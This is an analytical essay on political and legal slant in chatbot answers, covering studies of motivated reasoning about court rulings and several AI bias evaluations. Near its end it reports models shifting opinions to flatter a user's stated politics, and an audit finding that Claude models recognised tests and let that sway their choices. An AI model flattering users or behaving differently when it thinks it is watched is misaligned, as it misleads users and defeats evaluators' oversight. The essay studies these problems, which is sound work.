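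Even here, a single verdict can go wrong in the way Uscinski and Butler describe. Consider the claim "The Court ruled 6–3 that the order was unconstitutional", which is right about the vote but wrong about the sixth justice's reason. Careful fact-checkers using a rating scale could reasonably disagree over whether to rate it "mostly true" or "half true". A model can identify which part is right and correct the other without choosing a rating, although the meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues suggests that partial corrections change fewer minds.

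Fact-checking works badly for forecasts. Trump's claim that Congress could end birthright citizenship by statute is wrong as a statement of current law, but as a prediction about a future Court it was neither true nor false when he made it. A checker who rates it "false" has assumed, without saying so, that he meant it as a statement of current law, whereas a language model can address both readings.

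Fact-checking research helps least with whether the Court was right or whether birthright citizenship is a good policy. PolitiFact says it doesn't check opinions, and all the experiments described above start from an answer that the researchers treat as correct. No such answer exists for the strength of a legal argument. The *Post* and PolitiFact agreed only weakly about degrees of falsehood, which is a reason not to have a model grade legal arguments as "strong" or "weak" as though it were measuring something.

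Legal answers also need a different test of success from fact-checks, which work when the reader stops believing the claim. A reader can learn from a legal answer what the Court held and still think the Court got it wrong. Researchers who copied Martel and Rand's design for *Barbara* would therefore have to ask participants what the Court held and, separately, whether they agree with it. If they asked only whether the order was constitutional, they could not distinguish a supporter of the order who understood the ruling but sided with Justice Thomas from one whom the answer had failed to inform.

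## Do people judge legal reasoning by its outcome?

Unlike most news stories and fact-checks, a legal answer can rely on the authority of a court, whose job is to settle disputes between people who will never agree. That might make an unwelcome answer easier to accept. Bartels and Kramon (2024) divide explanations of public support for courts into two kinds. In the first, people respond to process, such as whether a court seems fair and stands apart from ordinary politics. In the second, they respond to outcomes, supporting a court when they like its rulings on policy or party grounds.

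Quoting the holding in *Trump v. Barbara* should persuade some supporters of the order that an answer is fair if people care most about process, but it will persuade few if they care most about outcomes.

Americans divide by party over Supreme Court decisions. The political scientists Jessee, Malhotra and Sen surveyed opinion on the Court's cases, some of which researchers have since put to language models. In the case on limits to worship during the pandemic, 77.4% of Republicans backed the ruling but only 29% of Democrats did. That gap could mean that people judge the ruling by its outcome, or that Republicans and Democrats sincerely disagree about how far the Constitution protects worship. To tell which, researchers have to keep the legal question the same and change only who benefits.

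### One video, two protests

In a Supreme Court majority opinion, Justice Scalia wrote about footage of a police chase, "We are happy to allow the videotape to speak for itself." Kahan quotes this line in *They saw a protest* before describing a 1950s experiment in which students from two Ivy League colleges reviewed the referee's calls in a football game between their teams. Students from each college were more likely to find mistakes in the penalties against their own side. Psychologists call this motivated cognition, the tendency to perceive facts in ways that suit one's values and loyalties.

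*They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the same thing happens with facts that decide a legal case. Participants played jurors in a lawsuit by protesters against police who had broken up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked a building's entrance, while the protesters said they had only argued passionately. Everyone watched the same video, but half were told it showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and half were told it showed one outside a military recruitment centre against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that barred openly gay people from serving.

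The researchers could find no stock footage that would pass for both protests. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, written by one of them, they used footage of a crowd protesting against the anti-gay Westboro Church in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2009. They first checked with judges and lawyers that viewers would believe either story.

Under American free-speech law, the government can punish people for blocking a doorway, but not for expressing an idea that others find offensive. A juror who dislikes the protesters' message is therefore supposed to ignore that message and consider only what the video shows them doing.

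The groups in this study are not political parties. Kahan and colleagues placed people on two scales of values. One runs from hierarchical (comfortable with traditional roles and authority) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist to communitarian. These were the shares of each group who saw the protesters blocking pedestrians, in figures from the paper quoted on the forum Hacker News:

| Group | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
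|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarians | 39% | 74% |
| Egalitarian individualists | 76% | 45% |
| Hierarchical individualists | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 56% | 35% |

Hierarchical communitarians, who tend to oppose abortion, were nearly twice as likely to see blocking when they thought the crowd was demanding equal treatment for gay soldiers. Egalitarian individualists shifted almost as much in the opposite direction. Participants also disagreed about whether protesters had screamed in pedestrians' faces, though one would expect a video to settle that question.

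People may have seen the same things and still answered differently. Someone who says the protesters "didn't block anyone" may know that they did and mean that they were justified. This matters little to the protesters, who win or lose on the juror's answer either way, but it matters more to a chatbot's developer, because a reader who rejects an answer out of loyalty may still have learned something from it.

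More recent experiments on protest have given less symmetrical results. Reimer (2025) asked people how acceptable they found particular actions, such as blocking a road, and again varied the cause. Conservatives found the same actions somewhat more acceptable when the protesters wanted to restrict abortion than when they opposed restricting it. But they objected equally to protests for and against defunding the police. The cause therefore sometimes made no difference to conservatives' judgments of acceptability, although one might expect such opinions to depend on the cause more than reports of the facts do.

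*Barbara* was mainly a dispute about what words mean and involved few contested events, so these findings apply more directly to questions where people disagree about what happened. For example, a model asked whether police used unlawful force at a demonstration has to describe the events before it can apply the law, and many readers will object to its description.

### Judges, lawyers, students and the public

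In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues studied how people interpret law rather than how they judge facts. They asked 800 members of the American public, 284 law students, 217 lawyers and 253 sitting state judges to decide two invented cases. Each case involved an ambiguous statute, and the researchers varied a detail that should have made no legal difference.

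In the littering case, the law forbade leaving "junk" or "other debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Whether the containers count as debris doesn't depend on who will drink from them. In one version, the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing illegally into the United States. In the other, they were construction workers who meant to drink it themselves while building a border fence.

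In the disclosure case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre, warning it that a job applicant secretly belonged to the other side of the abortion debate. Depending on the version of the case, the centre either offered abortion services or counselled women against abortion. The statute punished officials who "knowingly violate" a ban on such leaks, and the officer said he hadn't known about the ban. The question was whether "knowingly" required him to know only what he was doing or also that it was illegal.

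Among the public, 77% of hierarchical individualists found the aid workers guilty of littering, but only 41% of them found the fence builders guilty. Egalitarian communitarians went the other way, with 52% against the aid workers and 74% against the fence builders. To measure this across both cases, the researchers estimated

bias = P(finds a violation | that result suits the person's group) − P(finds a violation | that result offends the group).

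In the littering case, the two groups shifted by 36 and 22 points. The average, 29 points, matches the estimate from the researchers' statistical model. The figures below are averages across both cases.

| | Estimated bias | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 points | 16 to 28 |
| Law students | 12 points | −2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 2 points | −12 to 16 |
| Judges | −5 points | −17 to 7 |

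Judges and lawyers also mostly agreed with one another. Whichever version they read, clear majorities of both groups found that the containers were not debris and that the officer had broken the law. The public split close to evenly on most versions.

When the researchers asked about the risks of climate change and legal marijuana, judges and lawyers divided by their values much as everyone else did, so they were not simply less political people. Whatever kept their values from swaying them worked only on legal problems. Kahan and colleagues call it "situation sense", a phrase from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, and compare it to the way chess masters recognise a strong position without calculating every line. Years of practice teach lawyers to focus on the features of a case that matter rather than on whose side the defendant is on.

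The results for the public help to answer whether legal questions escape partisan perception. Suppose each yes-or-no answer reflects an underlying opinion that follows a bell curve. The gap between two opposed groups, in standard deviations, is then

d = Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares answering yes and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the curve. Across the two versions each of the protest video, the littering case and the disclosure case, the gap between the groups that the researchers expected to clash runs from almost nothing to 0.99, and averages about 0.65. Krismer's average for perceived bias in news was 0.67. The comparison is loose, because one figure is about legal judgments and the other about the fairness of an article, and because Kahan and colleagues chose cases likely to provoke people. But it gives no sign that a legal question protects lay readers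 from partisan perception, or that it makes them much worse.

About half of the egalitarian communitarians ruled against the aid workers, whose cause they would be expected to favour. Evidently, some people follow the statute even when they dislike the result.

### Lawyers as referees

If ordinary readers can't reliably separate the law from the result, a developer might ask lawyers to judge whether a model's answers are neutral. The 2016 experiment gives this plan some support, but mostly for practising lawyers. Law students were still noticeably biased in the disclosure case. When the officer had helped the anti-abortion centre, 86% of egalitarian individualists and 63% of hierarchical communitarians ruled against the officer. When the officer had helped the other centre, 65% of egalitarian individualists and 78% of hierarchical communitarians did. This bias is a reason not to rely on students,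 even though they are cheap to recruit.

The evidence is also weaker for lawyers than for judges. Kahan and colleagues compared how well different levels of bias would explain their results, using the ratio

P(results | no bias) / P(results | bias of a given size).

The results for judges were 20 times more consistent with no bias than with a 10-point bias, but those for lawyers were only about twice as consistent. The lawyers' results also fitted a 5-point bias just as well as no bias. So lawyers are very probably less biased than the public on problems like these, but a developer can't assume they have no bias.

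A more serious limit is that the researchers designed their cases so that the political detail had no legal relevance and an expert could set it aside. Judges can't decide some other cases without relying on values. Kahan and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Redding and Reppucci, in which law students' politics affected their rulings on whether to admit evidence about the death penalty's deterrent effect, while judges' politics did not. But when the question was whether the death penalty was constitutional, both groups tended to rule in line with their political values. Kahan and colleagues don't count this as bias, since answering that question under constitutional law requires moral judgment. This is a fair defence of the judges, but it doesn't help a developer who wants referees to agree, because the referees will still divide by their politics.

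Critics could also question how broad the judges' immunity is. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie found that judges reached different outcomes for sympathetic and unsympathetic parties. Kahan and colleagues interpret this as a professional sensibility that judges of all outlooks share, but it might equally be a shared bias, which an experiment that only compared liberal and conservative judges would not detect. The judges in the 2016 study were also volunteers, mostly recruited at judicial conferences, and their rulings had no real consequences.

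Lawyers should therefore be good at judging whether an answer reports *Barbara* correctly. A conservative and a liberal lawyer can both check that five justices relied on the Constitution and that Justice Kavanaugh relied on the statute. They should also be able to tell whether the answer describes Justice Thomas's argument about domicile as a competent advocate would. But the nine justices disagreed about whether Thomas was right, and a panel of lawyers probably would too.

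Kahan and colleagues predict that lawyers who disagree about a case can still recognise each other's reasoning as legally valid. If they are right, this would be very useful for judging answers to open questions. However, they measured how people ruled, not how people rated rulings they disagreed with, so the prediction needs a separate test.

The lawyers in the study were more egalitarian and more communitarian than the full sample, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations on each scale. A panel that reflected the profession could therefore lean one way on questions that involve values, even if every member were careful. A developer would do better to recruit lawyers from both sides and report where they disagree.

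Even perfectly neutral rulings would not convince the public that judges are neutral, a difficulty that Kahan and colleagues call the "neutrality communication problem". People without legal training usually can't check a ruling, so they rely on signs that an expert has handled it properly. When a case becomes a symbol in a political fight, they no longer interpret those signs reliably, and a neutral ruling can look biased to the side that loses. A model's answer will probably look biased in the same way, even if every lawyer on the panel has approved it.

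### Reasons, party labels and acceptance

Judges try to solve this problem by giving reasons. Simon and Scurich tested in 2011 whether this works on lay readers. Their later paper, *Effect of Expert Legal Commentary on Lay Judgments* (2013), reports that participants rated the judges and their decisions favourably when they agreed with the outcome and unfavourably when they didn't, even though the researchers had told them that every decision followed proper procedure. The pattern held for all four types of reasoning that the judges used, including one-sided and two-sided reasoning.

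This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a well-written explanation will make an unwelcome ruling look fair. It doesn't show that reasons are worthless, because a style of reasoning could raise everyone's ratings a little while leaving a wide gap between those who like the ruling and those who don't. That gap is a problem for a developer who wants equal approval from both sides, but a small rise on both sides would still be useful to one who wants as many readers as possible to take the answer seriously. Developers face the same choice between goals when they evaluate two-sided answers from models.

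Many people say that courts should decide on legal grounds alone, which suggests that a court would lose legitimacy by openly relying on anything else. In two experiments on the content of courts' reasons, Bonneau and colleagues found no such loss. They also found some evidence, which they don't present as firm, that legalistic reasoning can harm a court's legitimacy among people who dislike the outcome. That would contradict the idea that legal form lends authority. One possible explanation is that a technical argument looks like an excuse to someone who hates the result.

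Party labels have a clearer effect. Nicholson and Hansford (2014), in *Partisans in Robes*, described Supreme Court rulings as the work of a particular party's justices and measured whether people accepted them. They varied whether the decision was attributed to the Court or just to "the government". *Do Partisan Depictions of the Supreme Court Affect Public Acceptance* (Nicholson and Hansford, 2015), a summary of the work, reports that party labels mattered just as much with the Court's name attached. If people gave the Court special deference, its name should have weakened the labels' effect. Nicholson and Hansford conclude that the Court's uniqueness is "perhaps overstated", at least in winning acceptance or overcoming partisan reactions.

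A model that writes "the Court's conservative majority" or "two Trump appointees joined the ruling" supplies this kind of label. The second phrase might make *Barbara* easier for some Republicans to accept, but it also encourages readers to judge the ruling by who made it.

Readers will also rely on cues that the model didn't supply. Clark and Kastellec point out that Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the Court shifted when the presidency changed parties in 2001 and 2009. A new president doesn't alter existing rulings, so changes in the quality of the Court's reasoning can't easily explain these shifts. They are only correlations, though, and other things changed in those years too.

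A 2024 experiment by Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming supports this. Participants read about an executive from their own party who was offended by recent Supreme Court decisions and threatened to ignore future ones. Reading this raised their support for executives who defy the Court or attack it publicly. Participants were also more willing to vote for a candidate who had ignored a decision that harmed their party. Support for obeying a court therefore depends partly on what politicians say about it. Readers might judge the same answer about *Barbara* more harshly in a week when the president attacks the justices.

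### How much authority can a model borrow?

The experiments favour the view that lay readers discount legal form when they dislike the result. People's sympathies changed how they applied a statute, and the Court's name did not reduce the effect of party. The other view still holds for trained professionals, at least on technical questions, and may also hold for lay readers on the many legal questions that aren't politically charged. Kahan and colleagues think the public can usually recognise a valid ruling in ordinary cases, though their experiments tested only provocative ones.

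These studies measured whether people accept a ruling, respect the court or would decide a case the same way, not whether they know what the court decided. So they give much more reason to doubt that a model can persuade people that *Barbara* was right than to doubt that it can inform them of what the Court held.

A court's ruling also takes effect whether or not people agree with it, while a model's answer has no effect unless it convinces the user. A child covered by *Barbara* is a citizen even if the neighbours think the justices got it wrong. Nobody appointed the model, no higher body reviews its answers, and its name lacks the tradition behind the Court's. Even the Court's name did little to overcome party labels in Nicholson and Hansford's experiments, so there is little reason to expect "according to ChatGPT" to do better.

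A model can make clear whose authority it is relying on. "The Fourteenth Amendment protects these children" sounds like the model's own legal opinion, so a sceptical reader has to decide whether to trust a machine on constitutional law. If the model instead writes "Five justices held that the Fourteenth Amendment protects these children", readers can check this against the published opinion, even if they think all five justices were wrong.

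## Measuring slant in the text of answers

Human ratings of an answer's slant also reflect the rater's politics, so several groups have tried to measure slant from the text alone. Each method either assumes a standard of neutrality or works without one, and most do not penalize a model for getting the law wrong.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test assumes the equal-treatment standard and applies it to paired prompts, which a model answers separately. The test's documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, describes 1,350 pairs, made by combining 150 topics with nine tasks. The tasks are common ways of asking for help, such as requesting a persuasive essay, a funny story or an assessment of the evidence.

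A second model then grades the answers on three criteria. Even-handedness, the main one, measures whether both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. "Opposing perspectives" measures whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance with a sentence beginning "although". The third criterion is the number of refusals.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. The comparison was not quite fair, because Claude ran with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

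Developers have since replaced these models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes that model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. By October 14, Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site found no pair count, grader or margin of error for the 99% in the pages it checked. It ran 36 of its own prompt pairs through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge from outside Anthropic called the answers even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This result is reassuring but weak evidence, because even a perfect 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 90%, and the site's test was designed differently from Anthropic's.

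The other two measures are harder to interpret. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, the highest share of any model tested. But a model would score 50% whether it added caveats to every conservative essay and no liberal one, or to half of each group. Only the even-handedness grade could distinguish these two models. The test also covers one reply to one short prompt, and it weights all topics equally, so a dispute in the news every day counts no more than an obscure one.

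### A legal pair, graded by hand

In an invented pair of questions about *Trump v. Barbara*, one user asks, "What legal arguments support the majority's reading of the Citizenship Clause?" and another asks the same about the dissenters' reading.

Suppose the model gives the first user three arguments, based on English common law, the aim of undoing *Dred Scott*, and *Wong Kim Ark*. It gives the second user only Justice Thomas's argument about domicile. It then adds, "However, six justices rejected that reading of the Constitution, and it would cause serious practical problems."

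The model refused neither request, so it passes the refusal measure. One of the two answers acknowledges the other side, so the score for opposing perspectives is 50%. The pair fails on even-handedness because the first user got three arguments and no rebuttal, while the second got one argument and a rebuttal of about the same length, with no mention of Justice Alito's point about allegiance.

The second answer also gets the law wrong, because it counts Justice Kavanaugh among the six justices, and he ruled only on the statute. None of the three measures tests for legal errors.

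Now suppose the developer fixes the imbalance by adding Alito's argument and the dissenters' own reading of *Wong Kim Ark* to the second answer and removing its rebuttal. Both answers now open with the sentence "The Court held 6–3 that the Constitution protects these children," which is false and exaggerates the winning side's support. The pair passes on even-handedness anyway, because comparing two answers can't reveal an error they share.

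### Should models grade models?

Many people object to using one language model to grade another. A grader trained on similar text by similar methods may share the slant of the model it grades. Uscinski raised this problem about fact-checkers, whose agreement could come from shared bias. There is also a conflict of interest when the grader comes from the company whose model is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

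Anthropic responded by repeating part of the grading with other models. On individual pairs, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

These rates look better than they are because most pairs pass. The six models' scores average about 90%. If two graders each passed a random 90% of pairs, they would agree

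0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of the time without reading anything. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 therefore disagreed on 8% of pairs where chance would have produced about 18%. That is a real improvement on chance, but it still leaves room for the graders to differ over many of the hard cases.

An appendix to Anthropic's report describes some of those cases, from a check on 250 prompts. The graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue is complex and people disagree about it. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Claude failed both kinds. The graders were applying different standards of equal treatment, and adding a third model wouldn't settle which standard is right. For contested legal questions Claude's stricter standard seems better, since a model might make a vague remark about complexity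 instead of arguing the side it argues less well.

The second grader does more to address the concern that Claude grades its own answers too favourably than the concern that the two models share a bias. If both models underrate a conservative legal argument, their grades will agree but be wrong. A grader can also be out of date. If its training text ended before June 30, 2026, it would lack information about *Barbara* unless someone supplied it, and might mark a correct report of the holding as one-sided.

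### OpenAI's test

OpenAI grades each answer separately against its own description of objectivity. Its test set has about 500 questions on 100 topics drawn from party platforms and cultural disputes, with each topic phrased in five political tones. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to show what it considers objective, and used them to refine the grader's instructions. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, checks for the five faults in OpenAI's definition of bias, then gives a total score from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. The rubric is strict enough that even the reference answers did not score zero.

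In October 2025, OpenAI reported worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said that the GPT-5 models had reduced bias by about 30%. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while emotionally charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Biased answers mostly stated opinions as the model's own, covered only one side, or amplified the user's language.

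OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is hard to use because it covers all responses, and most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. If one response in a thousand concerned a political dispute, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one in ten of those political responses was biased. Someone interested in answers on birthright citizenship needs the rate among political answers.

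The test leaves out answers that rely on web search, which OpenAI treats as a separate problem because it involves choosing sources. This is a large omission for questions about recent law, because a model has to look up any ruling newer than its training text, and its choice of sources could slant the answer.

Asking the same question in five tones has an advantage over asking for two opposite essays, because a tester could compare the facts in the five answers, such as the vote count in *Barbara*. A grader that reads one answer at a time will miss a difference in the count unless it already knows the correct one.

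### Models and justices on one scale

Political scientists place judges on a left–right scale by looking at who votes with whom. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, applied this technique to 40 models alongside 16 Supreme Court justices. For each of 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026, they told each model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge, described the case, and asked for "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". Individual justices' votes were available for 1,444 of the cases, and the rest were mostly unsigned orders and summary rulings.

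The scaling works backwards from the votes. It assumes that each voter i has a position θᵢ on a line, and that

P(voter i chooses Side A in case j) = Φ(βⱼθᵢ − αⱼ),

where Φ turns a position on a bell curve into a probability. The number αⱼ captures how hard it was for Side A to win votes from anyone. The number βⱼ captures how sharply the case divided left from right, and it is close to zero when everyone voted the same way. A computer then finds the positions and case numbers that best fit all the votes together. Nobody has to label a ruling liberal or conservative. The researchers only fixed Justice Scalia on the positive side and Justice Ginsburg on the negative side, so that higher means more conservative.

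Every model was to the left of Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy, whom Aldahoul and colleagues call moderate conservatives. GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B and GPT 5.4 Mini were among the closest to the centre. A few small models, including Llama 3.2 1B, were further left than Justice Jackson. But when the researchers counted how often each model agreed with each justice, most models agreed with Republican and Democratic appointees at similar rates.

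Both results can be true because the Court decides many cases unanimously or nearly so. For example, a set of 100 cases might include 70 unanimous ones and 30 that split the Court by party. A model might vote with the Court in 56 of the unanimous cases, and side with the liberals in 18 of the split cases and the conservatives in 12. It would then agree with the liberals in 74% of all cases and with the conservatives in 68%, which looks almost even. But the scale depends almost entirely on the 30 split cases, where the model favoured the liberals by three to two.

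I trust the broad result more than the exact order, because the scale puts Justices Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett nearer the centre than Kennedy, who wrote the Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage.

That ordering would surprise most people who follow the Court. Models made up 40 of the 56 voters, so disagreements among models may have shaped the scale as much as those among justices. The three newer justices also heard fewer of the cases.

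The scale has no neutral point, so Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias", arguing that it has no clear meaning when neutrality is undefined. The middle of the Court can't serve as the neutral point, because the opinion survey by Jessee and colleagues found the Court more conservative than the public. A model that agreed with the average American would therefore look left-leaning compared with the justices.

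Voting as a judge is also a different task from answering a user. A model could explain both sides of *Barbara* with equal care and still choose one when forced. It may also remember how a case came out and repeat the result, so its vote would partly reflect memory. Another experiment by the same researchers suggests that the difference between the tasks matters. People who discussed a policy issue with a model that hadn't been told to take a side did not move detectably towards that model's measured position. When the researchers told models to argue for one side, people's attitudes moved by more than 10 percentage points compared with those conversations.

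A single overall position can also hide differences between issues. When Aldahoul and colleagues put survey questions to models "as voters", Mistral Large gave liberal answers on immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Such a model might look moderate overall and still slant its answers on the issue a user asks about.

Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S. and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used 32 Supreme Court cases to look for the source of the models' political lean. They asked eight models about each case 30 times, using six wordings, and recorded how often each model supported the Court's decision. They then searched large collections of training text for documents about the cases and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the ruling. Across the cases, the models' support followed the training text and did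 not closely match public opinion.

The eight models are old. GPT-4o is the best known, and T0 predates ChatGPT. Only two, both versions of OLMo, had trained directly on the text the researchers examined. The finding also seems to conflict with one from Aldahoul and colleagues, who compared three model families before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. They found that the raw versions were mostly near the political centre and the chatbot versions were near strong Democrats. Both findings could hold, because a shift that affects all cases equally doesn't change a correlation across them. Training text could determine which issues a model is more liberal on, while the later training moves its answers to the left on all of them.

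### Quizzes and the *Washington Post* test

Much of the older evidence that models lean left comes from quizzes such as the Political Compass Test, in which respondents say whether they agree with 62 statements. A model counts as neutral if it scores at the centre of the quiz's scale, but that centre depends on which statements the quiz's makers chose.

Forced-choice quizzes can also exaggerate a lean. Suppose a model favors the liberal option by 55% to 45% on each of 50 questions and always gives its likelier answer. It will choose the liberal option all 50 times. A user who asked the same model an open question might still get a fair account of both sides.

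*The Washington Post* avoided multiple choice in a test it published in June 2026, but its instructions created a similar problem. It asked six models political questions and recorded whether each reply gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of replies, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases, while Grok and Gab's Arya, which their makers present as conservative alternatives, leaned left more than half the time.

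The *Post* had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun that removed these conditions one after another. The table gives the share of replies with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the *Post* reported | 80.0% | 43.3% |
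| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions dropped | 15.8% | 0% |

The second and third rows are the strongest evidence, because only the instructions changed and the questions stayed the same. The last row depends on a judgment about which questions to drop. The rerun kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, for which the *Post* had treated "yes" as the right-wing answer. Removing it seems fair, although a different cutoff would have produced a different number.

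GPT-5.5 still appeared to lean left in the rerun. Under stricter grading, 72.6% of its replies in the final set showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side, compared with 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. So GPT-5.5 usually presented both sides and then favoured one. Counting which sides appear in a reply exaggerates slant when replies have to be short, and misses it when a model mentions both sides but gives one little weight. Other models assigned the stricter grades, so the objection to model graders applies here too, though the person who ran the test checked some of the basic labels by hand.

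Counting sides works especially badly for settled law. If asked to say in 30 words whether Trump's order is in force, a model should say that the Supreme Court ruled against it. The *Post*'s method could record that as a one-sided liberal answer. The LessWrong post makes the related point that most conservatives accepted birthright citizenship until recently. If a party changes its position, the same answer will score as more slanted on a test tied to the parties' current views.

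### Answers that depend on the asker

All these tests assume that the tester gets the same answers as everyone else. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) checked this with six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models opinion questions from Pew surveys and changed only a short introduction, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For each of the 500 questions on which the parties differ most, they measured whether the model's answers were closer to those of real Democrats or Republicans. On the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

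| Introduction | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats | Replies naming the Democratic answer as the one wanted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative introduction moved answers about eight times as far as the progressive one, measured by the distance between the models' answers and the survey respondents'. The imbalance is smaller in the percentages above, where the conservative introduction shifted answers 28 to 62 points to the right and the progressive one shifted them 10 to 17 points to the left. All six models crossed the midpoint when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

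Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat a question with no introduction as coming from an auditor who expects a liberal answer. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. Introducing the asker as a university researcher barely changed the answers.

This may be right, but the eightfold gap has a simpler explanation. A model that leans left and tends to agree with whoever is asking would hardly change its answers for a progressive, because it already agrees with them, but would change them a lot for a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel also acknowledge that models' statements about what an asker wants are weak evidence of how the models produce their answers. They don't dismiss the default lean as an artefact, but their results show that one score from one kind of prompt can't predict what users with different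 politics will read.

Some of the shift may not be flattery, because a model might take the introduction "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for an answer from the conservative standpoint. The questions were also about opinions, so the study doesn't show that models change their account of the law to suit the user. A model that agrees with a conservative about immigration policy might still report the holding in *Barbara* correctly to everyone.

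Newer models may also recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's automated behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36% of those of Opus 5.5, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. These audits cover behaviour in general, so they don't show that models act more even-handedly during political tests, but they are a reason to treat a 99% score on recognisable test prompts with some caution.

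Studying real users' conversations would avoid much of this. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III are studying what chatbots tell voters. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the three researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy.

### Which methods could catch a legal error?

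Most of these methods would not detect the slant in the false statement that six justices found the order unconstitutional, even though it favours the winning side.

| Method | Standard it assumes | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Equal treatment of two opposite requests | Only if the two answers differ and the grader notices |
| OpenAI's five faults | OpenAI's description of objectivity | Only if the grader knows the law and counts the error as a fault |
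| Court-based scaling | None, since it compares voting patterns | No, because a vote contains no account of the law |
| Political quizzes | The centre of the quiz's scale | No |
| The *Post*'s count | Both sides' arguments appear | No |
| Fact-checking each answer | Accuracy | Yes, if the checker knows the law |

The company Forum AI used the last approach in May 2026, and also graded answers for bias and choice of sources. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that Grok's rate was nearly 52%, and that Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, while those from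 the other three chatbots leaned left.

Forum AI's most quoted figure is that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or sources. Only 36% contained an error, so at least 54% failed on bias or sources alone. The 36% figure is the better measure of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the errors favor one side, because an inaccurate model may make mistakes in both directions.

To find that out, a tester needs an answer key and a record of whom each error helps. For *Barbara*, lawyers from both sides could agree on a list of checkable points, such as the legal ground for each justice's vote and whether Congress can override the holding with an ordinary law. A checker would then mark each mistake as helping supporters of the order, helping its opponents, or helping neither. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes that help one side or the other across many legal questions, and 30 of them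 help liberals. If the mistakes are independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about twice in a thousand tries. Thirty repetitions of the same mistake about Kavanaugh would be much weaker evidence, because they might all have one cause.

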